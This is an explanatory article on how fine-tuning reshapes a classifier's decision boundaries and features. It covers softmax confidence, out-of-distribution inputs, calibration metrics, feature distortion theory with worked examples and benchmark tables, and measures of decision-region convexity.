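# How fine-tuning changes a neural network's decision boundaries, and what the network keeps from pre-training on unfamiliar inputs

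## Source models, target models and decision regions

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and picks one answer from a fixed list. Developers usually start with a network already trained on a large, broad collection of data (pre-training) and continue training it on a smaller collection that suits the task (fine-tuning). The network before fine-tuning is the source model, and the network after it is the target model. The two collections can differ greatly in size. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (Plested and Gedeon, 2022) gives the example of 1.3 million labelled photographs for pre-training and a few hundred medical images for fine-tuning. Pre-training can improve accuracy. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10,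 a set of small images in ten classes, from 94% to 98%.

Suppose a source model has learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of 1.2 million photographs that includes many dog breeds and several types of truck. Fine-tuning it on dog photographs to tell breeds apart produces a target model. We then show the target model a photograph of a pickup truck. The dog photographs are a sample from the fine-tuning distribution, the whole population of inputs from which the fine-tuning data came. The truck is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input because it is unlike anything in that population, even though the pre-training data included many trucks.

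The truck example raises three questions. How has fine-tuning changed the regions of input space assigned to each answer, and therefore which region the truck falls in? What information about trucks does the target model retain, whatever answer it gives? If the source model classified the picture as "pickup truck" with high confidence, does that help in deciding whether to trust the target model on the same picture?

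### From photograph to confidence

A classifier of this sort has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns the photograph into a list of numbers called features, written $z$. The last layer is the head. It holds a list of weights $w_c$ and a single number $b_c$ (the bias) for each class $c$, and from these it computes a raw score, the logit:

$$o_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c$$

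Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(o_c)}{\sum_k \exp(o_k)}$$

*Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) explains that the exponential makes every score positive, the division makes the scores sum to 1, and the order of the classes stays the same. The model's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability.

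In an example with only three classes, the source model gives the truck photograph a logit of 4 for "pickup truck", 2 for "beagle" and 1 for "collie". The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If we remove the truck output and leave the other two logits unchanged, the model classifies the photograph as a beagle with confidence 0.73.

The picture is no more like a beagle than before. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −6 and −7 would also give 0.73 and 0.27. The confidence is therefore a share divided among the available classes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the underlying premise the closed-set assumption, meaning that a model trained on cats and dogs implicitly treats these as the only classes that exist. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) attributes overconfident errors on new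 categories to the same premise, since softmax divides the whole input space among a fixed number of classes.

### Decision regions and their boundaries

A decision region is the set of all inputs that get the same answer. The border between two regions is a decision boundary, which *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) describes as a surface with one dimension fewer than the space it divides, as a line divides a map. On the boundary between classes $a$ and $b$, the two classes have equal logits. Some definitions, including the one in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), require only this, but Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, adds that no third class may score higher. This excludes, for example, a photograph on which "beagle" and "collie" both have a logit of 1 but "pickup truck" has a logit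 of 4, because the photograph is well inside the truck region and a small change to it will not change the answer.

Because softmax preserves order, the tie needs only the logits. Setting $w_a \cdot z + b_a$ equal to $w_b \cdot z + b_b$ and collecting terms gives

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot z + (b_a - b_b) = 0$$

With two features this is a straight line, and with three it is a plane. So under a linear head, the boundaries in feature space consist of flat pieces. In input space, where each pixel is a dimension, they are generally curved because the feature extractor bends and folds the space. Yousefzadeh notes that the extractor can also map many different images to the same feature point. If it mapped a truck image and a dog image to the same point, no head could assign them to different classes.

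Fine-tuning can change two things in the equation, the head ($w$ and $b$) and the features ($z$). To see the difference, suppose there are two features, with $w_a = (1, 0)$, $w_b = (0, 1)$ and both biases zero. The boundary is the line $z_1 = z_2$, and a photograph with features (3, 2) gets answer $a$.

If fine-tuning raises $b_b$ to 2, the boundary in feature space shifts to $z_1 = z_2 + 2$. The photograph's features are unchanged, but the network now classifies it as $b$, with a score of 4 against 3 for $a$. Fine-tuning could instead leave the head alone and change the extractor, so that the photograph's features become (2, 3). The boundary in feature space then stays where it was, but the photograph crosses it, so the boundary in input space has moved past the photograph. The network's answer changes from $a$ to $b$ in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the features or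 putting a different head on them.

### Which weights change, and whose head

Kumar and colleagues compare the two most common procedures. In linear probing, the developer freezes the feature extractor and trains only a head, so every photograph, including the truck, keeps exactly the features it had in the source model. In full fine-tuning, training starts from the source model's weights and updates all of them, so the features and head change together. The features of unfamiliar inputs may change less than those of the training inputs, and this difference causes what Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion.

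A third procedure restricts the change itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ and add to it the product of two thin matrices, which are all that training updates:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W_0$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $m$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $n$, where the rank $r$ is small and the constant $\alpha$ sets the scale of the update. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this gives 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. $B$ starts at zero, so the target model begins as an exact copy of the source model, and subtracting the update later recovers the source model. Hu and colleagues updated only the attention layers of language models, which pass information between words. These layers belong to the feature extractor, so updating them moves the decision boundaries by changing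 the features.

A low-rank update often leaves the target model closer to its source than full fine-tuning does, but not always. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews evidence that low-rank tuning on instructions shifts a language model's word predictions less than full fine-tuning does. But in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that low-rank tuning produced strong new directions unlike any in the source model's matrices, while full fine-tuning almost never produced such directions among the ten strongest. In their experiments, models tuned with low-rank updates usually forgot less of the pre-training data, but with some choices of learning rate and $\alpha$ they forgot more, at nearly the same accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

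The developer also has to decide what to do with the head. Kumar and colleagues attach a new one with random starting weights, which is the usual choice when the new task has its own list of classes. A new head for dog breeds has no truck output, so the target model cannot label any photograph "pickup truck", even if its features still separate trucks from dogs cleanly. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, instead keep the old head with all its classes and fine-tune on some of them. The head still has outputs for the rest, called the absent classes, but training on dogs alone tends to lower the truck logit relative to the dog logits.

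A target model that never answers "truck" may have lost something it learned in pre-training, or its new head may have no "truck" output. The failure is evidence about fine-tuning only if the model kept the old head. Generative language models usually keep theirs, because their "classes" are the pieces of text that can come next, and that vocabulary normally stays the same.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

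Researchers commonly describe unfamiliar inputs by two kinds of shift from the training data. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in what the inputs look like while the correct label for any given input stays the same, and semantic shift as the appearance of classes absent from the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates covariate shift with a system that must work at night, and semantic shift with a bicycle that the system should flag as an unknown concept.

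Describing inputs to a fine-tuned model requires a third term, because these two refer to a single set of training data. *LEVI* (2024) distinguishes the pre-training, fine-tuning and test distributions. Treating pre-training data separately divides semantic shift into two cases, depending on whether a class absent from fine-tuning appeared in pre-training, so there are three kinds of input in all.

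**The same classes in a new style.** One example is a charcoal sketch of a beagle. The correct label is one of the target model's classes, so the only question is whether the model still chooses it. Accuracy can still fall a good deal. Kumar and colleagues describe a network that was 98% accurate on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning but 82% accurate on STL, another image collection.

**Classes known only from pre-training.** The truck belongs to a class that the model saw in pre-training but not in fine-tuning. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, call such inputs "PT-OOD" and expect them to become more common as pre-training collections include more of the web. The target model could still name the truck if it kept the old head, but a new head has no correct class for it, so the best outcome is that the system detects this and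 abstains.

A scan of a liver, for example, would be new to both the source model and the target model. Yousefzadeh remarks that a network trained on everyday objects may label such a scan "airplane" with 100% confidence. Because neither model has relevant training, the source model's confidence is no more trustworthy than the target model's.

Real test sets do not always fit these divisions. Miyai and colleagues used low-resolution collections, including CIFAR-10, as examples of inputs that the pre-trained network has no information about, reasoning that such images look unlike ImageNet's. But CIFAR-10 contains trucks and dogs, so its classes are familiar even though its style may be new. With large language models, it is hard to name any text that is certainly new. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on machine-written stories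 and then inserting typing errors, of which the training text had essentially none. This makes the test clean, but only for a toy model. Unfamiliarity is also hard to define geometrically. In a network with 64 features, Yousefzadeh found that every ordinary test image lay outside the smallest convex shape that encloses all the training points, so lying outside that shape is not a useful definition of unfamiliar.

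### Calibration and ranking

Confidence can be useful in two separate ways. The first is that the number itself can be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for instance, 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each group by its size:

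$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The second is that confidence can rank right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures this, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. You draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win. Ties count as half a win, so an uninformative confidence score gets an AUROC of 0.5.

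Suppose the target model, with its new head, classifies images of six dogs and four trucks. It labels all six dogs with the correct breed but also gives each truck a breed label, so six answers are right and four are wrong. This gives 6 × 4 = 24 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The table shows three ways the model might assign its confidence, with groups 0.1 wide for the ECE.

| Confidence on the six dogs | Confidence on the four trucks | ECE | AUROC |
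|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 on each | 0.60 on each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 on each | 0.85 on each | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.95 on each | 0.85 on three, 0.97 on one | 0.32 | 0.75 |

The first row is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the trucks. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) gives this flat profile as its example of a zero ECE that carries no information. The second row is badly overconfident, yet a threshold at 0.9 would catch every truck. In the third row, one truck has a higher confidence than all the dogs, so six of the 24 bets are lost. The ECE still improves, because that truck falls into the same group as the dogs and offsets their slight underconfidence. Martin-Maroto and colleagues also prove that ECE can stay below $1/n$ while a wrong answer has a confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

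Rescaling the confidences does not change AUROC as long as their order stays the same, and a rescaling fitted to these ten photographs can also correct the second row's calibration by moving the dogs' 0.95 up towards 1 and the trucks' 0.85 down towards 0. But the correction holds only for the mixture of inputs that the developer used to fit it, so calibration measured on dogs does not guarantee calibration on trucks. If the mixture changes to two dogs and eight trucks, a flat confidence of 0.60 comes with an accuracy of only 20%, and ECE rises from zero to 0.40. The AUROC in the first two rows does not change.

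An AUROC also depends on which two groups the score is meant to separate. In the ten-photograph example, separating right answers from wrong ones is the same task as separating dogs from trucks, because the model was right on every dog and wrong on every truck. With other inputs the tasks can differ, because the model can misname a dog and correctly name a sketch. A detection test measures how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, while a test of trustworthiness measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. A score may do well on one test and poorly on the other.

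The question about the source model relates that model's confidence to whether the target model's answer is correct. On a sketch of a beagle, high source confidence might well accompany a correct target answer. On the truck, the source model has a confidence of 0.84 in "pickup truck", but the target model's answer has to be wrong if it uses a new head. The same source confidence can therefore accompany a correct or an incorrect target answer, depending on the kind of unfamiliar input.

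## Theory: how training on some inputs changes predictions on others

Fine-tuning a network only on dog photographs also changes its output for a photograph of a truck, because the network uses the same weights for both. When a training step adjusts a weight to raise the "beagle" score on a dog photograph, it also changes the scores for every other input that depends on that weight.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study this effect in language models. For one small training step on an input $x$, the log-probabilities at another input $x'$ change by approximately

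$$\Delta \log p(x') \approx -\eta \, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x)$$

in the form that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. $G$ is the error at the training input: the model's probabilities minus the correct answer, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. $K$ multiplies the gradients of the logits at one input by those at the other, so it is large when the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities.

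*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that $K$ stays fairly stable during training in an example with handwritten digits, and that $G$ changes gradually in a separate example. Since $G$ shrinks as the model fits an example, training on a dog photograph changes the prediction for the truck mostly while the model is still wrong or unsure about the dog.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, split the change in logits into a part due to the head and a part due to the feature extractor. The head's part equals the learning rate times the error (label minus probability) times $(z(x')\cdot z(x) + 1)$, where $z$ stands for the features and the 1 comes from the bias.

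Suppose a dog photograph has features (2, 1) and a truck photograph has features (1, 2). For the dog photograph, the source model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "beagle", 0.3 to "collie" and 0.2 to "pickup truck", and the right answer is "beagle". The errors (target minus probability) are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step on the head using the dog photograph changes that photograph's three logits by 0.30, −0.18 and −0.12. The truck photograph's logits change almost as much, by 0.25, −0.15 and −0.10, so its "pickup truck" logit's lead over "beagle" shrinks by 0.35. If the two photographs had perpendicular features, the change in the biases alone would still shrink that lead by 0.07.

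### Features that change and features that stay

Full fine-tuning also changes the features, and one step of training is too little to show the consequences. Kumar and colleagues therefore analyse a model simple enough to follow through the whole of training. The feature extractor is a matrix $B$, the head is a vector $v$, and the output is a single number, $v^\top B x$. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, the right answers in $Y$ and squared error as the loss, the gradient for the feature extractor is

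$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

Each update to $B$ ends in the factor $X$. If an input $x$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $Xx = 0$, so no update changes its features $Bx$. If an input lies partly in the span of the training inputs, updates change the features of that part and leave those of the perpendicular part as they were.

The head multiplies the features of every input. During fine-tuning, it adapts to the new features of the training inputs, but the model also applies it to the old features of other inputs. Feature distortion causes errors through this mismatch.

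A model with two input dimensions and one feature is enough to show this. Let the feature be $z = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ in the source model, and let the output be $v \cdot z$, where $v$ is the head. The true answer is $2(x_1 + x_2)$, so the source feature is already correct and only the head has to change, to $v = 2$. A new head starts at $v = 0$, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with the answer 2.

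Under gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\dot v = -2(vb_1 - 2)\,b_1, \qquad \dot b_1 = -2(vb_1 - 2)\,v, \qquad \dot b_2 = 0$$

Multiplying the first by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ gives the same quantity, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its initial value of −1. Training stops when $vb_1 = 2$, so $b_1^4 - b_1^2 - 4 = 0$, which gives $b_1 \approx 1.60$ and $v \approx 1.25$. The trained model is correct at (1, 0), but at (0, 1) it predicts $v b_2 \approx 1.25$ instead of the true value, 2.

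| Procedure | $v$ | $b_1$ | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.25 | 1.60 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Full fine-tuning, head learning ten times faster | 1.75 | 1.14 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Linear probing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Linear probing keeps $b_1$ fixed at 1, so it has to reach $v = 2$, which gives correct predictions on every input. Fine-tuning the full network afterwards changes nothing, because the training error and all the gradients are already zero.

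Suppose we classify an input as positive if its output exceeds 1.5. Linear probing puts the boundary at $2x_1 + 2x_2 = 1.5$, and full fine-tuning puts it at $2x_1 + 1.25x_2 = 1.5$. Both lines pass through (0.75, 0), since the training example fixes the output along the first axis. But the fine-tuned boundary is rotated about that point and crosses the second axis at 1.20 instead of 0.75, so (0, 1) is on the wrong side.

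Stopping early would not help, because $v$ rises from 0 to 1.25 and never gets near 2. Whether the output is too low or too high depends on where the head starts. From $v = 3$, the same calculation ends with an output of 2.91 at (0, 1), which is too high.

### The theorem

Kumar and colleagues prove that something similar happens in many dimensions. Their inputs have $d$ dimensions, the extractor produces $k$ features, and the training inputs span a subspace $S$ of dimension $m$, with $m < d - k$. They suggest 10,000, 100 and 5,000 as typical sizes. (The two-dimensional example is too small to meet this condition, though the mechanism is the same.) The theorem also assumes the following:

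- The ideal model is $v_\star^\top B_\star x$, and the source features $B_0$ are good, meaning that they lie within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $B_\star$ once one allows for rotation.
- The shift is large: the out-of-distribution inputs vary in every direction, including those that the training data lack. Their second-moment matrix is $\Sigma$.
- Every direction that the source features use lies at least partly outside $S$. The cosine of the largest angle between the feature directions $R_0$ and the space $S^\perp$ perpendicular to the training data measures this, and it must be above zero.

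Then at every moment $t$ of fine-tuning, the out-of-distribution error satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest singular value of $\Sigma$ and $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the ideal model written as one vector. The quantity $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures how badly the starting head $v_0$ matches the ideal one. A random or zero head usually matches badly. With perfect source features ($\epsilon = 0$) the bound is then positive, so fine-tuning never reaches zero error. If the features are poor, the right-hand side falls below zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

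The proof assumes that the fine-tuned model has low error everywhere and derives what this implies about the starting head. Outside the training span, the features are still those of the source model, which are nearly ideal, so the current head must be close to $v_\star$ for the output to be right there.

The next step uses the many-dimensional version of the conserved quantity in the example: $vv^\top - BB^\top$ stays constant throughout training. Multiplying it by $v_\star$ on both sides gives

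$$(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - \|B_0^\top v_\star\|^2 = (v_t^\top v_\star)^2 - \|B_t^\top v_\star\|^2$$

If the whole model is nearly right and its head is nearly $v_\star$, then $B_t^\top v_\star$ must be close to $B_0^\top v_\star$, and those two terms almost cancel. Then $(v_0^\top v_\star)^2$ must be close to $(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2$, so the head must have been well aligned with $v_\star$ before fine-tuning. A head that was poorly aligned at the start can reach $v_\star$ only if the features of the training inputs change with it, which makes the model wrong on those inputs. In the example, the model gets (0, 1) right only if $v = 2$, which forces $b_1 = \sqrt5$ and an output of 4.47 at the training input.

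Kumar and colleagues also show that as the source features approach perfection, the ratio of linear probing's out-of-distribution error to fine-tuning's approaches zero. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better than linear probing within the fine-tuning distribution, because it can correct the features there. If the features are perfect, linear probing followed by fine-tuning keeps the out-of-distribution error at zero.

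The last result assumes perfect features, which would not need fine-tuning. For imperfect features, the paper gives a lower bound on the error of fine-tuning but no upper bound on the error of probing first. The main theorem guarantees errors in only some directions outside the training span, and its extension to all of them is a conjecture.

### Accuracy on ten shifts

In the same paper, Kumar and colleagues tested whether deep networks behave this way. They fine-tuned on six image collections and tested on ten others that had the same classes but a different source or style. For DomainNet, they fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Living-17 has different varieties of the same animals, such as black bears for fine-tuning and polar bears for testing. For FMoW, they fine-tuned on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.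 They used CLIP, a model pre-trained on images with captions, for ImageNet. For the other collections, they used versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had been pre-trained in different ways. They chose learning rates and stopping points without using the out-of-distribution images.

Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy inside the fine-tuning distribution, then outside it.

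| Test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing first, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then STL | 97.3 / 82.4 | 91.8 / 85.1 | 97.5 / 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 / 92.3 | 91.8 / 82.7 | 97.5 / 93.5 |
| Living-17 | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
| DomainNet | 84.5 / 55.5 | 89.4 / 79.7 | 91.6 / 80.7 |
| FMoW | 56.5 / 32.0 | 49.1 / 36.6 | 51.8 / 36.8 |
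| Average of all six, then all ten | 85.1 / 59.3 | 82.9 / 66.2 | 85.7 / 68.9 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers tried to reproduce the original datasets as closely as possible, so they lack the large shift the theorem assumes. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning was almost ten points more accurate on average than full fine-tuning alone outside the fine-tuning distribution, and no less accurate on average inside it.

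Linear probing beats full fine-tuning by seven points on average, but most of that gap comes from three of the ten distribution shifts. It leads by about 18 to 24 points on each of DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and by only about one point on average across the other seven.

When Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point by out-of-distribution accuracy, fine-tuning still did worse than linear probing, at 61.3% against 67.1%. This fits the claim that the error is present throughout training. When they started Living-17 from a weaker source model, fine-tuning did better out of distribution too, at 71% against 66%, as expected if the argument depends on good source features.

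The third check, which measured how far each image's features moved during fine-tuning on Living-17, fits the theory less well. The average distance was 0.0188 for images from the fine-tuning distribution and 0.0167 for the others. The first group moved more, as predicted, but in the linear model features outside the training span don't move at all, whereas here the other images' features moved 89% as far. Probing first cut both distances to about 0.001. These results are good evidence that probing first preserves features, but much weaker evidence that the damage comes from some features moving while others stay still.

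### Why probing first preserves features

In a deep network, a better starting head is only part of the reason. Tomihari and Sato give a formula for the change in any input's features, under the approximation that the network responds linearly to small changes in its weights:

$$z_{\text{after}}(x) - z_{\text{before}}(x) = \eta\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i$$

Here $\Theta$ measures how much the extractor's weights have overlapping effects on its outputs for $x$ and the training input $x_i$, $V_0$ is the starting head, and $\delta_i$ is the error on $x_i$. For a linear extractor, $\Theta$ is zero when $x$ is perpendicular to the training data, which recovers the lemma behind the theorem. In a deep network, there may be no input for which $\Theta$ is zero.

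Probing first makes the errors $\delta_i$ smaller, which tends to reduce how much the features change. It also makes the head much larger, because the usual classification loss keeps falling as correct logits grow, and linear probing can increase them only by changing the head. Tomihari and Sato found that in RoBERTa, an older language model, linear probing raised the size of the head from 0.95 to 24.8 on one small text dataset, while full fine-tuning left it at 0.96.

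A larger head $V_0$ lets the network correct its outputs with a smaller movement of the features, because the feature change grows in proportion to the head, while the part of the logit change that comes from features grows with its square. In experiments that rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller changes in features, including on out-of-distribution text.

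The large head can make the model overconfident. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, predictions were grouped by confidence. The largest gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy was 64 percentage points with probing before fine-tuning and 53 points without it. Dividing all logits by a constant fitted on validation data cut these gaps to 14 and 26 points, but this was tested only on familiar text.

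The approximation behind the formula covers only a single short stretch of training, as Tomihari and Sato acknowledge. In the two-dimensional example, the head starts at zero, so the formula predicts no change in the features, but $b_1$ ends at 1.60. All of the distortion comes from later steps, after the head has grown.

### How the starting weights decide what carries over

The fine-tuning data usually leave many models possible, all with zero training error. Which one does training reach? Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, answer this for diagonal linear networks. In these, each input coordinate has its own first-layer weight and its own output weight, and the product of the two is that coordinate's coefficient. (A second, negative pathway lets the network start from zero.) They show that training picks the solution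 with the smallest value of a certain penalty, and that the penalty depends on the source model's coefficients and on three sizes:

- the overall size of the weights before pre-training;
- the relative size of the two layers, from −1 (the output layer dominates) to 1 (the first layer dominates);
- the size to which the developer resets the head before fine-tuning.

Depending on the settings, training falls into one of four regimes. Each is either "rich" or "lazy", and either kind may or may not depend on pre-training. In a rich regime, training favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients and learns features for them, while in a lazy regime it spreads the solution over many coordinates and leaves the features largely unchanged.

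A small case shows how much the regime affects predictions away from the training data. The source model has coefficients (1, 4), and the only fine-tuning example is the input (2, 1) with the answer 2. The model in every row of the table fits that example exactly.

| Regime | What training in effect minimises | Coefficients | Output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pre-training | Sum of the coefficients' sizes | (1, 0) | 0 |
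| Lazy, independent of pre-training | Sum of squares | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| Rich, dependent on pre-training | A mixture (relative size −0.9, other two near zero) | (0.66, 0.68) | 0.68 |
| Lazy, dependent on pre-training | Sum of squares, each divided by the size of the source coefficient | (0.5, 1) | 1 |

No regime is best for every task. In the calculations of Anguita and colleagues, the lazy regime that depends on pre-training did best when the new task used exactly the old task's coordinates, and the rich regime that depends on pre-training did best when the new task needed only some of them. When the tasks shared no coordinates, it was better to ignore the old ones and find a few new ones. They also prove that a network cannot have both the strongest preference for few coefficients and the strongest dependence on pre-training.

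They then looked for the same effects in larger networks. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random splits. Shrinking either the early layers or all the weights before pre-training improved accuracy on the two new classes. A smaller head at the start of fine-tuning helped at intermediate amounts of data. Smaller early layers also helped when they fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers, and shrinking the input layer of a one-hidden-layer Transformer generally helped on modular arithmetic. But the ordering of individual settings was not always consistent, and they did not control how much the image tasks overlapped.

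These tests measured accuracy on the new task, not on the 98 old classes. After fine-tuning, the ResNet's last layer used fewer dimensions, nearly all of them kept from the source model. It is unknown whether the network still needed the lost dimensions to tell the old classes apart.

The theory also resets the model's output to zero before fine-tuning, which discards the source model's answers and keeps only its features. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyzes fine-tuning that keeps the answers. In the limit studied, training does not penalize a coefficient inherited from the source model as long as it keeps its sign, but penalizes a new one by its full size. If the data is noise-free and no inherited coefficients are wrong or irrelevant, the number of examples needed is of order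 $s + m\log d$, where $s$ of the $d$ coordinates matter and $m$ of those are new. For 20 relevant coordinates out of 10,000, two of them new, this is about 38, ignoring constant factors. Without the source model, the corresponding figure, $s\log(d/s)$, is about 124.

Fine-tuning can also leave in place inherited coefficients that the new task does not need. With noisy data and a suitable stopping rule, Declèves and colleagues prove that training finds every relevant coordinate and adds no irrelevant ones, but some irrelevant ones from the source model may remain.

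### What linear models leave out

The first layer of a linear model can only stretch and mix the input coordinates, so it cannot learn a nonlinear feature, such as one that responds only above a threshold. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies networks that can, because each hidden unit outputs zero when its input is negative. The source model has already learned $m$ features, and the new task needs those and one more.

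Linear probing before full fine-tuning gives the old features the wrong output weights, because they have to make up for the missing new feature. Full fine-tuning must then readjust the head, which changes the old features too. Boursier and Flammarion simulated this with 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. They measured the damage by fitting a new head to the pre-training task and recording its error. Probing first worked well for a while, but then deteriorated until the damage was comparable to that from full fine-tuning alone.

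Training the head much faster than the features throughout fine-tuning worked. In the two-dimensional example, a head that learns ten times faster already raises the output at (0, 1) from 1.25 to 1.75. In the simulation, the network learned the new feature with almost no distortion, though it needed many more passes through the data. The supporting proof assumes that the speed ratio goes to infinity, that the old features start out exactly right, and that all the features are perpendicular to each other.

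The results on real images still hold despite the simulation. On Living-17, probing first changed the features very little and raised accuracy. An ImageNet-scale source model probably has most of the features needed to tell 17 kinds of animal apart. The risk is greater for tasks that require something the source model never learned, and there is much less evidence for probing first on those tasks.

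Linear models also don't capture how fine-tuning changes the features of unfamiliar inputs. In Kumar and colleagues' model, fine-tuning leaves the features of an input unchanged if that input is perpendicular to the training data. In a deep network, the same weights detect edges, textures and shapes in both dogs and trucks, so training on dogs also changes the features of trucks. Mathematically, this change need not be harmful, and Mai and colleagues found that the features of classes absent from the fine-tuning data can even improve.

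The theorem is about regression, where every input has a true value. It therefore matches the case of a beagle sketch, which has a correct breed, but not that of a truck shown to a model with a new head for dog breeds, which has none. The theorem's model also has no softmax, so a low output at (0, 1) is a prediction error and doesn't indicate how confident a classifier would be there.

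## Measurements of decision regions before and after fine-tuning

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and nobody can map a network's decision regions in a space that large. Researchers instead test the network at the inputs they have and at points between them.

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, used this approach to measure how convex the regions are before and after fine-tuning. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. Their interest came from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that natural concepts form convex regions in the mind. If so, people can generalise by interpolation, because any point between two examples of a cat also represents a cat.

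### Two measures of convexity

Both measures apply to one layer of the network at a time, using the list of numbers that the layer produces for each input. To measure the Euclidean convexity of a class, Tětková and colleagues

1. collect the layer's outputs for all the inputs that the network assigns to the class;
2. draw pairs of these at random;
3. place ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two members of each pair;
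4. feed each of the ten points through the remaining layers and record the network's answer.

A pair's score is the share of its ten points that get the same class, and the class's score is the average over all pairs.

A straight line between two inputs can pass through points that no real input would produce, because the data often lie along a curved surface. Graph convexity avoids this by using only paths through real data points. The method links each input to its ten nearest neighbours and sets the length of each link to the distance between the two points. For a pair from the same class, it finds the shortest path along the links. The score is the share of intermediate points on the path that the network assigns to that class. If the path between two beagle photographs runs through four others, and the network classifies three of them as beagles and one as a collie, the score is 0.75.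 Two directly linked points score 1, and two points with no path between them score 0. With random labels, the average score is roughly one divided by the number of classes.

At the last layer before the head, Euclidean convexity is always 100%, because each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Suppose two points are both classified as "beagle", and the "beagle" logit exceeds the "collie" logit by 3 at one and by 1 at the other. The difference changes linearly between them, so it is 2 at the midpoint and never falls below 1. The "beagle" logit also stays above every other class's logit, so the whole segment is classified as "beagle". This is true of any linear head, even an untrained one, so a perfect score at this layer doesn't show anything about fine-tuning.

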